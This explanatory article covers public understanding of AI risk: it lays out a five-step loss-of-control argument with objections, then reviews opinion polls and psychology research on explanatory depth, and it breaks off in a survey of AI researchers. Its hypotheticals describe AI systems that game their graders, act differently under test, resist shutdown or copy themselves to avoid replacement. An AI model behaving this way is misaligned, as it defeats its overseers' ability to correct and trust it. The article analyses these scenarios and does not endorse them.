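# How commentators and the public learn about AI risk, and how agreement differs from understanding

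## What people hear about AI risk, and where they hear it

AI risk means the harms that artificial intelligence causes or might cause. Some are already happening, such as software that treats job applicants unfairly, or fraud with cloned voices. Others have not happened yet and may never happen. The most serious of these are existential risks, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control over its own future. The research on these risks is published in technical papers and long reports, which few people read. Most people learn about the subject from headlines, videos, podcasts and talks, and from commentators, meaning the columnists, hosts and film-makers who explain AI to an audience but are not AI researchers.

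People can form a firm opinion about AI risk from a headline or a video without learning the reasons behind it. To tell whether someone with that opinion also understands it, an observer has to know those reasons.

### The argument that AI could escape human control

Philosophers and AI researchers have written many versions of the argument. A short one has five steps, and critics have a serious objection to each.

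1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work, including planning and acting over months, and they will probably succeed. *Objection:* AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. Politics, business and war give slow and muddy feedback, so skill in the one may not carry over to the other.

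2. Nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue what people intend, a task that researchers call alignment. Developers do not write a goal into a modern AI system. They reward outputs that score well, and a system can learn to score well, for instance by pleasing whoever grades it, without acquiring the goal its developers had in mind. *Objection:* today's assistants mostly do what their users mean, and developers find and correct faults with every release. Ordinary engineering may keep up.

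3. A capable system with the wrong goal would tend to work against human control. Very different goals give an agent the same useful sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because a system achieves nothing once someone switches it off and almost any project goes better with more money and computing power. The name for this claim is instrumental convergence. It implies that a goal need not be hostile to be dangerous. *Objection:* the reasoning fits an agent that pursues one long-range goal at any cost. A system that learned to finish limited tasks and stop may have no such goal. A chess program plays to win and does nothing to prevent anyone from closing it.

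4. People would not notice the problem, or would not correct it in time. A system that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test, and competition between companies and between states rewards whoever deploys first. *Objection:* failures would probably start small, in weaker systems that engineers catch, and developers can set other AI systems to watch for them.

5. Systems outside human control could overpower humanity, after which people would have no say over the future or would be dead. *Objection:* intelligence is not the same thing as power. AI runs on power stations, chip factories and human labour, and armies and rival AI systems would stand in the way. Losing control also falls some way short of extinction.

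The steps form a chain, so the probability of the conclusion is the probability that all five hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. At 50% a step, the result is about 3%. People in the field use the informal name p(doom) for a person's overall estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Critics of multiplying steps point out that the chain describes only one of several routes to disaster, and that splitting any story into more steps tends to lower the final probability.

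The total also doesn't show where people differ. Someone who gives 80% to four of the steps but 5% to instrumental convergence ends at 2% instead of 33% because of a single question. A question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main dispute is called a crux. Public estimates of the danger are at least as far apart. Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank that polls the American public about AI, listed some that the blogger Scott Alexander had collected. They ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades. Readers can't tell from these numbers alone what each person thinks about the steps.

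Other critics dispute the priorities rather than the steps. They think biased decisions, surveillance, fraud and lost work deserve attention first, because these hurt identifiable people now and laws can already address them. Some add that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products seem nearly all-powerful and drawing attention away from what those products do today. Those who worry about extinction usually reply that governments can work on both, and that some measures, such as outside testing, would help with both. That reply is partly fair, but newspapers and parliaments have limited time. A person can accept all five steps and still think present harms come first, or reject all five and still be very worried about AI.

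### A sentence that most people accept

The best-known public expression of the extinction worry is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its full text is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement made news because of who signed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, so the heads of three leading AI companies were warning about their own products. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and the climate writer Bill McKibben. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350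 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not.

The organisers wanted to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A short statement helped with both, and according to a news report on the website TechYes, they trimmed the text to make it as broadly acceptable as possible. Someone who feared a system with the wrong goal could sign alongside someone who feared terrorists with an AI-designed virus, so the statement does not show that even the signatories had the same reason for signing.

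Pollsters soon put the sentence to the public. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported that 70% of US voters agreed with it. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The institute is not a neutral sponsor. It launched with this poll and describes its mission as demonstrating that the public's concerns are valid and pressing lawmakers to act. The research group AI Impacts calls it a "pro-caution advocacy organization". Its release is also inconsistent, giving the share who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% further down.

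A second poll also suggests that a majority agrees, though perhaps a smaller one than the first poll found. Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023 whether they agreed with the sentence, and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Part of the difference may be because the first poll sampled voters and the second sampled all adults.

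Agreement with the sentence is no evidence that a person knows the argument, because the sentence gives only a conclusion and a comparison. A voter can agree after working through the five steps, but can also agree because any risk of extinction sounds like something governments should look into, or because Hinton signed. Agreeing because Hinton signed is deference, which means holding a view because people you trust hold it, without judging the reasons yourself. Deference is often sensible, since nobody checks the engineering of every bridge. But experts disagree about AI, so a person who defers has to pick whom to trust.

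Older polling shows how readily people give this sort of agreement. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 people whether they agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. Half agreed, according to figures collected by AI Impacts, but only 37% in the same survey called AI unsafe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 13% of the sample agreed that AI is the greatest existential threat but did not call it unsafe.

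Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample for their reasons. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* focuses on the 31.2% of respondents who disagreed, but notes that people who agreed generally wrote less informative comments. Many just restated their agreement at greater length. One wrote that AI "has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously". The researchers did not formally count such answers, and people may know more than they write in a survey, but nothing in those comments suggests that the majority had the five steps in mind.

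The dissenters' answers were more informative. Among them, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, often naming climate change, an objection that is compatible with every step of the argument. Another 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, many without giving a reason. A further 21.6% disputed the timing of the first step, saying that AI is not a threat yet. One of them recalled writing a school or college paper about the dangers of AI in 1984. Many in this group thought that AI being harmless today was reason enough to do nothing now, but they rarely said there would be time to act later, which their conclusion requires.

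Smaller groups gave reasons closer to the central dispute. Some 8.8% said that people would keep control, typically because a computer does only what someone programmed it to do, which is not true of systems that learn from data. Another reason, given by 5%, was that AI lacks feelings or consciousness, but instrumental convergence requires neither. One respondent admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just shut off the computer running it. The third and fourth steps of the argument are largely meant to answer that question, which is central to the dispute and which the respondent apparently raised without having met the argument.

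### Where the news comes from

None of the 2026 surveys described below included a question about where people learn about AI risk. The closest evidence is about news in general. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. The polling company asked them how often they get news from each of several channels on a smartphone, computer or tablet.

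| Channel | Often | At least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| News websites or apps | 37% | 76% |
| Social media | 41% | 75% |
| Search engines | 29% | 75% |
| Email newsletters | 11% | 37% |
| Podcasts | 11% | 34% |
| AI chatbots | 4% | 19% |

Where people get news online varies considerably by age. Among adults under 30, 56% often get news from social media and 27% from news websites or apps, while 47% of those aged 65 and over often use news websites or apps. The question leaves out television, radio and print, so the table covers only online news.

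Researchers describe people's use of chatbots for news very differently. Verasight found that 61% of adults never get news from a chatbot, while the University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, based on a national survey in December 2025, calls AI "a major gateway to news and information". Much of the difference is probably because the tracker's description covers information as well as news. Someone who asks a chatbot whether AI is dangerous is looking something up, and may well not count the answer as news.

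Pew Research Center's *Americans’ main sources of information on various topics are diverse* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked US adults for their main source of information on eleven topics, from vaccines to foreign policy. AI was not one of them. The closest was federal regulation of technology and media companies, for which 44% named the news media, 19% social media, 10% government sources and 3% school or formal education. Another 17% said they get no information on the topic. Both the social media share and the share with no information were the highest for any of the eleven topics. If AI risk is similar, which is a guess, people rely on social media for it more than usual, and an unusually large minority get no information about it.

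These figures show how many people each medium reaches, but little about how deeply it covers an argument. Podcasts reach about a third of adults and social media reaches far more, but a podcast may spend two hours on an argument that a social media post covers in ten seconds.

### Hearing, worrying and understanding

Almost everyone has heard of AI. In the South Carolina survey, 96% of respondents had, and 90% knew of particular tools such as ChatGPT. But having heard of AI doesn't mean having heard of a given risk, and the dominant fear in that survey was job loss.

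Worry is widespread too, but how widespread depends heavily on the question. In a September 2026 CNN poll run by the research firm SSRS, three-quarters of Americans said the rapid growth of AI made them feel more "fear and concern" than "hope and excitement", and the remaining quarter chose hope, according to PowerTalk 1460's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about the possibility that AI could surpass human intelligence.

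In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, a middle option that CNN's poll lacked. In Pew's poll, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. The polls also differed in other ways. Pew asked about daily use and CNN about rapid growth, and CNN interviewed people later, in a month full of alarming press coverage. But the missing middle option could by itself account for much of the difference between Pew's 52% and CNN's 75%. Pew's figure had hardly changed from 50% in June 2025.

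Large majorities also express concern about survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The five-step argument is about autonomous AI, so the 73% who were concerned about survival include many people whose main fear is not the one the argument describes.

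Similar caution applies to the Chapman University survey of American fears, published in October 2026. AI entered its top ten for the first time, with AI "harming the political process" in third place and "hurting the economy" in seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). The broadcast also mentioned lower-ranked fears about the environment, work and personal relationships. None of these is a fear of losing control of AI. Chapman had finished its interviews in the spring, before the autumn's news. Ranks also don't measure how many people share a fear. In the previous edition, Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% of respondents were "afraid or very afraid" of AI replacing people in the workforce, and 69.1% were afraid or very afraid of corrupt government officials.

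Marketplace's correspondent reported from the Chapman data that heavy users of AI worry less about it, but he could not tell whether use reduces worry or whether optimists use AI more. The difference may also be small. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026 half of all Americans called themselves worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users.

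People can also agree that a danger deserves priority without worrying about it much. In the June 2023 poll in which 59% agreed with the extinction statement, Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of adults worried at most a little about AI in their daily lives. The median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15% and the average was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, which offered verbal options instead of asking for a percentage, an estimated 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". The researchers doubted that respondents understood what their percentages implied.

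Public worry about AI matters politically, whatever its basis. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report for the Associated Press that 64% of Americans hold this view, and that about eight in ten consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Legislators can act on these opinions without knowing how many of the people who hold them could explain why control might fail.

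Understanding an argument is harder than hearing about it or worrying about its conclusion. It means being able to state the steps, say which of them an opponent denies, give the best objection, and apply the reasoning to a new case. None of these polls tested any of this, and only experiments that make people explain their beliefs come close. The same standard applies to people who aren't worried. Someone who calls the danger science fiction should be able to say which step fails. Suppose a company reports that its scheduling software copied itself to a second server the night before engineers were due to replace it. Someone who has only heard of the risk will recognise the story, and someone who worries about it will be frightened. Someone who understands the argument will ask whether the copy served a goal the software had or was just a routine backup.

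## Experiments that ask people to explain what they believe

Psychologists test whether people understand something as well as they think they do by asking them to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University introduced the standard procedure in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They found that people believe they can explain how everyday things work in much more depth than they can, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

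### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to rate their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. Wilson describes this training in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. It showed participants what a poor, a middling and a thorough explanation of a crossbow would look like. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) recount in *Understanding, fast and shallow* that participants next had to write out how four of the items work, step by step, with a causal chain connecting the steps. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

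Along the way, participants re-rated their original understanding. Ylikoski (2009) reports in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that the ratings dropped and many people were shocked by how little they knew. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate from two of the original studies that the drop was 0.49 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 1.5 points, that is a drop of about three-quarters of a point.

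People's ratings of their own knowledge hardly fell when they were asked to name capital cities, retell the plot of a film or describe how to cook pasta. The illusion is therefore more specific than ordinary overconfidence, and Keil has suggested several reasons for it. Someone trying to recall a capital knows at once whether the name has come to mind, but an explanation has no obvious end point, so it is hard to tell when parts are missing. People also mistake knowing what something does for knowing how it works, as when they know that brakes stop a car and feel that they understand brakes. And they seldom have to explain anything in full, so they rarely discover the gaps. The same reasons apply to beliefs about AI. Like the knowledge that brakes stop cars, "it will outsmart us" and "we can always switch it off" state an outcome without explaining how it would happen.

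Part of the drop may come from answering the same question twice rather than from discovering a gap, since people tend to give higher ratings the first time than the second, whatever happens in between. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) therefore included a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. Wilson notes that this group's ratings also fell, though by less than the ratings of people who tried to explain something. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average on a second measurement, has also been proposed as an explanation, but it can't easily account for a fall in a whole group's average because it would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones.

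Meyers and colleagues also found that people who had tried to explain how a zip works lowered their ratings of how well they understood other things, such as how snow forms. Failing at one explanation apparently makes people more modest about their understanding in general. Wilson found that some of this modesty remained a week later.

These ratings are still self-assessments. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, an international survey, compared self-assessments with performance. More than 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could pick the definition and the explanation that scientists most widely accept, from three options each. Picking an explanation from a list is also much easier than producing one.

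*The Curse of Expertise* found that more educated people accurately judged their knowledge of generally familiar topics but overrated their ability to explain topics from their own college major. Presumably they had once understood the material and did not notice how much they had forgotten. A computer science degree is therefore weak evidence that someone can explain the case for or against AI risk.

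### Whether explaining makes people more moderate

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) extended the procedure from everyday objects such as zips to politics, where people hold strong opinions about complicated systems. They recruited 198 Americans online and asked about six policies, including sanctions on Iran, a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants rated their understanding of all six and then explained how two of them would work. After they gave these explanations, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

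The researchers also tested whether people's opinions changed after they tried to explain the policies. Beforehand, 87 of the participants rated how strongly they were for or against each policy. Extremity was measured as the distance from the neutral midpoint, from 0 to 3, and the average fell from 1.41 before the explanation to 1.28 after it. People who have just written a bad explanation may tone down their answers out of embarrassment, so the other 111 participants gave their positions only afterwards. Their average was 1.19, also lower than 1.41. Both differences are small, and opinions on two of the policies, merit pay for teachers and the retirement age, barely moved.

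In a second experiment, one group explained how a policy works while another listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Listing reasons did not change opinions. The researchers think this is because a reason can be a value, a rule or something a person has heard, none of which requires much knowledge. Only 112 people remained in the analysis, and the difference in opinion change between the two groups was borderline statistically significant. In a third experiment, 92 people were offered a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or give to a campaign group. Among people with strong views, those who had explained how the policy works were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

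Later evidence has not supported the finding well, but it was attractive because it suggested an easy remedy for polarisation. In the Association for Psychological Science press release *Extreme Political Attitudes May Stem From an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach called it "a rare case" of a mental process that makes people back away from extreme positions.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and the third once, with 343. They preregistered all three studies, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not choose a flattering analysis later. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the policies, but their opinions did not become more moderate.

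*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three studies with 5,139 citizens of Hong Kong, run after the political conflict there. People who explained their understanding of a policy took more extreme positions, the reverse of the original result. Perhaps people in a divided city who begin by explaining a policy end up defending it. Crawford and Ruscio did confirm the older finding that justifying a belief strengthens it. In *I Know That I Know Nothing*, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo tested in 296 people whether lowering their confidence about policies would weaken their prejudice against those who think differently, and found no evidence that it did.

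Asking people to explain what they believe is a reasonable way to expose a lack of understanding but a poor way to change their opinions. These experiments don't show that either side of the AI risk debate would come round if it thought harder, though each likes to suppose this of the other. Someone who finds that they can't explain why AI might escape control, or why it won't, may stay exactly as worried or as calm as before. The middle position isn't necessarily the best informed one either.

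The difference between reasons and mechanisms is still useful, whether or not it changes opinions. "I don't trust the companies" is a reason to worry about AI, and "people have always panicked about new technology" is a reason not to. Both may be good reasons, but neither describes how a system would come to resist its operators or what would prevent it.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

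Researchers can't easily tell a justified self-rating of 6 from an inflated one. Studies of overclaiming get round this by asking people about things that nobody can know because the researchers made them up.

Delroy Paulhus and colleagues set out the method in *The over-claiming technique* (2003). They gave people a long list of names and terms from subjects such as history and science, and asked how familiar each one was. One in five items was invented. If two people both say they recognise 80% of the real items, but one also claims 10% of the invented items and the other claims 70%, the first knows a good deal and the second is mostly just saying yes. The gap between the two percentages indicates knowledge and the overall tendency to say yes indicates exaggeration, whereas a self-rating mixes the two together.

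In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how familiar they were with a list of financial terms that included invented ones, such as "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about personal finance, the more familiar they said the invented terms were. The pattern persisted in a similar test with biology terms, even when the researchers warned participants that some were fictitious. The researchers then gave some people an easy geography quiz that made them feel like experts, and these people claimed more knowledge of American places that do not exist. This last experiment is the most telling because the quiz changed how knowledgeable people felt without teaching them anything about the places. Most research of this kind has tested adults, as Ma (2021) points out in an undergraduate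 thesis on children's beliefs.

An interviewer could do the same with AI by asking a guest about instrumental convergence, alignment and an invented "Halvorsen threshold". A guest who claims to know all three has claimed to know a term that doesn't exist. But the test catches only bluffing. A person can recognise every real term, reject every false one and still not understand how the argument fits together.

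People can also feel that they understand something because they know others do. In experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016), which Wilson summarises, participants read about made-up phenomena, such as a rock that glows by itself. They rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily available, even though they had not seen it. If that holds for AI, then learning that Geoffrey Hinton understands the danger, or that another famous scientist has refuted it, will leave some people feeling that they understand it too. Explainer videos may have a similar effect. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that people who watch someone explain something seem particularly prone to overestimate how much they have understood.

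### Passing for someone else

In a more demanding approach, people imitate someone whose views or knowledge they do not share, and those who do share them judge the imitation. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine might count as thinking if a questioner could not tell its written answers from a person's.

The economist Bryan Caplan adapted this to politics in a 2011 blog post, *The Ideological Turing Test*. Paul Krugman, a left-leaning economist, had said that liberals could describe what conservatives think but that conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, responded by proposing a test in which he would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, liberal readers would question all six for an hour, and the readers would then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians.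 The blogger Leah Libresco soon organised a version about religion, in which atheists and Christians each answered questions both as themselves and as the other side, and readers voted on which answers were sincere.

In a version of the test about AI risk, a worried person would write as a sceptic, and sceptics would judge the result. This would expose caricatures, such as a sceptic who says "I only care about profit" or a researcher who fears extinction and says "I think the film was basically right". But the test has two weaknesses. Judges may react to tone and vocabulary, so a good mimic can pass on style alone. The test also rewards sounding like a typical member of the other side, who may not know the best case for that side. To pass as an average respondent in the 2023 polls on extinction, an impostor would have needed to produce only a sentence or two. Caplan sensibly set a higher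 standard by choosing social scientists as the comparison group.

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has studied the same ability in science. He spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, but never worked as a physicist himself. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine researchers compared the two sets of answers. Seven of the researchers could not tell which set was which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

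Collins calls this interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do without being able to do the work. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners. In other experiments, he and his colleagues found that colour-blind people were good at passing for people with normal colour vision, having spent their lives among people who talk about colour. People without perfect pitch were bad at passing for people who have it, because hardly anyone grows up hearing people talk about perfect pitch.

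In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Robert Evans also described the levels below this one. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", a fact short enough to print on a beer mat, which might help someone win a quiz but not do anything else. The next is what people learn from popular books and journalism, followed by what they learn from reading research papers on their own. Even people who read the papers can't tell from them which results the field takes seriously. Collins's example is a 1990s paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research. It appeared in a physics journal and looked important, but the specialists ignored it.

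Collins's work is encouraging for columnists and podcast hosts, because they do not need to have trained an AI model to discuss the risks competently. But Collins needed years to become fluent, and a week of reading before an interview will get most hosts to the level of good journalism at best. Fluency also does not show that a view is correct. The nine judges established that Collins could talk like a physicist, but they did not test whether gravitational-wave physicists are right. Someone who spent years only with people who fear AI, or only with people who dismiss that fear, could become fluent in that group's arguments.

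### When relying on experts is reasonable

Most people can explain little about AI, but a classic argument by the philosopher John Hardwig suggests that they can still reasonably hold opinions about it. Suppose Anna has good reason to believe that Ben, a physicist, has good reasons for a claim. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that Anna then has good reason to believe the claim too, even if she has never seen Ben's reasons and could not follow them. Physicists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. If it is irrational to believe what one has not verified, then scientists are irrational about most of science. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

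Drawing on psychology, Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that laypeople's explanations are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and that scientists may not be so different. Science still works, he argues, because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand.

Hardwig's argument requires Anna to have good reasons to think that Ben has good reasons. Fame is a weak one, and the requirement is harder to meet when experts disagree. Realising one's own ignorance may help a little. In earlier experiments that Meyers and colleagues describe, people tried and failed to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, and then learned of a consensus view on it. The failure led them to revise their opinions more when the consensus was among professional economists than when it was among members of the public. The same happened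 when they had tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. So although failing to explain something does little to moderate people's views, it may help them choose better whom to listen to.

If deference can be rational, what is understanding for? The philosopher Alison Hills addressed this question in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that if the friend is reliable, Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she still doesn't understand why. To understand why, she would have to be able to follow an explanation, give one in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in a similar case with slightly different reasons.

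The last ability matters most in practice. Eleanor would have to go back to her friend to ask about eggs or leather. Similarly, when a company announces a new kind of AI system, someone who has learned from a trusted expert that AI could escape human control can't assess the system and has to wait for the expert's next interview. Hills was writing about morality, where she thought people have special reason to work things out for themselves. The case for doing so is weaker with engineering questions, but the public dispute about AI also includes questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should decide.

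Ylikoski, writing about science, likewise treats understanding as an ability and distinguishes it from the feeling of having understood. The feeling is useful because people use it to judge when they can stop looking for information, but it often comes too early. Asking people what would have happened if things had been different tests whether they have the ability. A person who understands a car can say what will happen if the brake fluid leaks. The more such questions someone can answer, and the more varied the questions are, the deeper their understanding.

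### Four questions to ask

These experiments and arguments suggest four questions for anyone who has a view about AI risk.

1. Can they state the steps of the argument? Rozenblit and Keil asked for the same thing with zips and can openers.
2. Can they name the step that an opponent denies? Knowing only that opponents reject the conclusion is not enough.
3. Can they give the best objection to their own view, in a form that opponents would accept as theirs? This is Caplan's test in miniature.
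4. Can they say what would change their mind? This is one of Ylikoski's what-if questions, and like Hills's last ability it requires applying the reasons to a situation that has not come up yet.

The questions work for any kind of AI risk. Someone worried about biased hiring software should be able to explain how a program that learns from past decisions picks up the prejudices in them, and what an audit would have to find before they stopped worrying. The example here uses loss of control because its five-step argument is the most disputed. Four imaginary people say whether they think AI might escape human control, and each can score up to two points on each of the four tests.

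The first person is worried: "AI is getting smarter than us, and once it is, it won't let us turn it off. Even the people who built it are scared. Anyone who says otherwise is making money from it. I'd stop worrying if somebody proved it was safe." The answer mentions growing ability and resistance to shutdown but doesn't explain why a system would have the wrong goal or care about being turned off, so it earns one point. The remark about money covers the opponents' motives but not which step they reject, and the answer includes no objection. Nobody can prove that a technology is completely safe, so the person is in effect saying that nothing would end their worry.

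The second person is just as worried: "Developers reward a system for good scores, but they can't check which goal it has learned. If the goal is a bit off, a very capable system still has reasons to keep running and gather resources, and it may behave well whenever it notices it's being tested. By the time such systems run companies and power grids, we might be unable to take back control. Most sceptics deny that training produces long-range goals. Their best point is that today's assistants finish a task and stop, and if that stays true of much stronger systems, most of my argument fails. I'd worry less if we could reliably read a model's goals." This answer earns full marks until the last sentence, where the person names the right sort of evidence but doesn't explain how anyone would know the reading was reliable. A better answer would describe a trial in which one team trains different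 goals into a hundred models and a second team, without being told the goals, identifies nearly all of them.

The third person is unworried: "It's a program. It does what people tell it, and if it goes wrong you pull the plug. People who worry about this have watched too many films. I'll change my mind when a machine attacks someone." The steps are missing, and the opening claim is wrong about systems that learn from data. Pulling the plug is a challenge to the fourth step, that people would not correct the problem in time. It gets one point rather than two because the answer ignores the possibility that a system hides the fault until it is too late. The last sentence gets a point for naming something that could happen, but an attack is a poor sign to watch for. Factory robots have killed workers through simple malfunctions, and a system that quietly took over decisions might never attack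 anyone.

The fourth person is unworried too: "The fear is that we'll build very capable systems whose goals are slightly wrong, and that they'll resist correction because nearly any goal is easier to reach if you stay switched on. I think that last step is the weak one. We train systems to finish limited jobs, and finishing a job doesn't require wanting anything afterwards. The best counterargument is that companies want agents that work alone for months, and training on jobs that long might create the persistence I say isn't there. I'd think I was wrong if a system in ordinary use, with nobody trying to provoke it, went out of its way to avoid a shutdown that had no effect on its task." This answer loses one point because it doesn't explain how a system might get past its tests and overpower people.

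| | Worried, superficial | Worried, informed | Unworried, superficial | Unworried, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the steps | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Names the disputed step | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gives the best objection | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Says what would change their mind | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

The two informed people get the same total but disagree about the conclusion, so the marks can't settle who is right. Marking does help identify the question to investigate, which is whether training produces long-range goals, because both informed answers depend on it. These two people could discuss that question productively, whereas the two superficial ones could only trade accusations about money and films.

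Whoever grades the answers has to know the arguments and must not give extra points for agreement, which is difficult for anyone with a view. Articulate people will score higher than their understanding warrants, and anyone can memorise four good answers or have a chatbot write them. An unexpected follow-up question about a new case is the best protection against that.

A fifth possible answer is "I don't know the argument. I'm worried because several scientists I have reason to trust are worried, and I'd change my mind if most of them did." It scores perhaps one point out of eight. By Hardwig's standard it may be rational, and it is more honest than either superficial answer. But it adds nothing to the scientists' evidence, so a thousand people who give it should count as no more evidence than the scientists they trust.

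## A survey of AI researchers who agreed about the risk but did not know the arguments

Many AI researchers may not have weighed the arguments about AI risk themselves, although people who defer to them assume that they have. Severin Field surveyed 111 people who work on AI for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most of them thought that catastrophic risks deserve attention, but most knew little or nothing of the term "instrumental convergence", which names the idea behind the third step of the argument about losing control. Field suggested that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from ignorance of the research than from disagreement with it, but the data support this only weakly.

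### Who took part and what they answered

Field ran the survey during a fellowship at ERA, a Cambridge programme that also funded it. Field emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly one in ten replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Field also invited researchers from the ERA fellowship, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

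Respondents first rated how well they knew eight terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four were from machine learning: machine learning algorithms, logistic regression, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields. The other four were from AI safety: instrumental convergence, the alignment problem, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

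Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews and used the language model Claude to extract the objections. Each respondent next read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again.

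Only 87 people, 78% of those who started, reached the final third of the survey, whereas AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the figure for its own 2023 survey of AI researchers at 95%. Some of the groups were also tiny. The average ratings that Field gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh (1.29 is nine sevenths, rounded), so they almost certainly come from seven people.

### Knowing the name and knowing the idea

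Field gives the shares at the two ends of the familiarity scale, and subtraction gives the middle.

| AI safety term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

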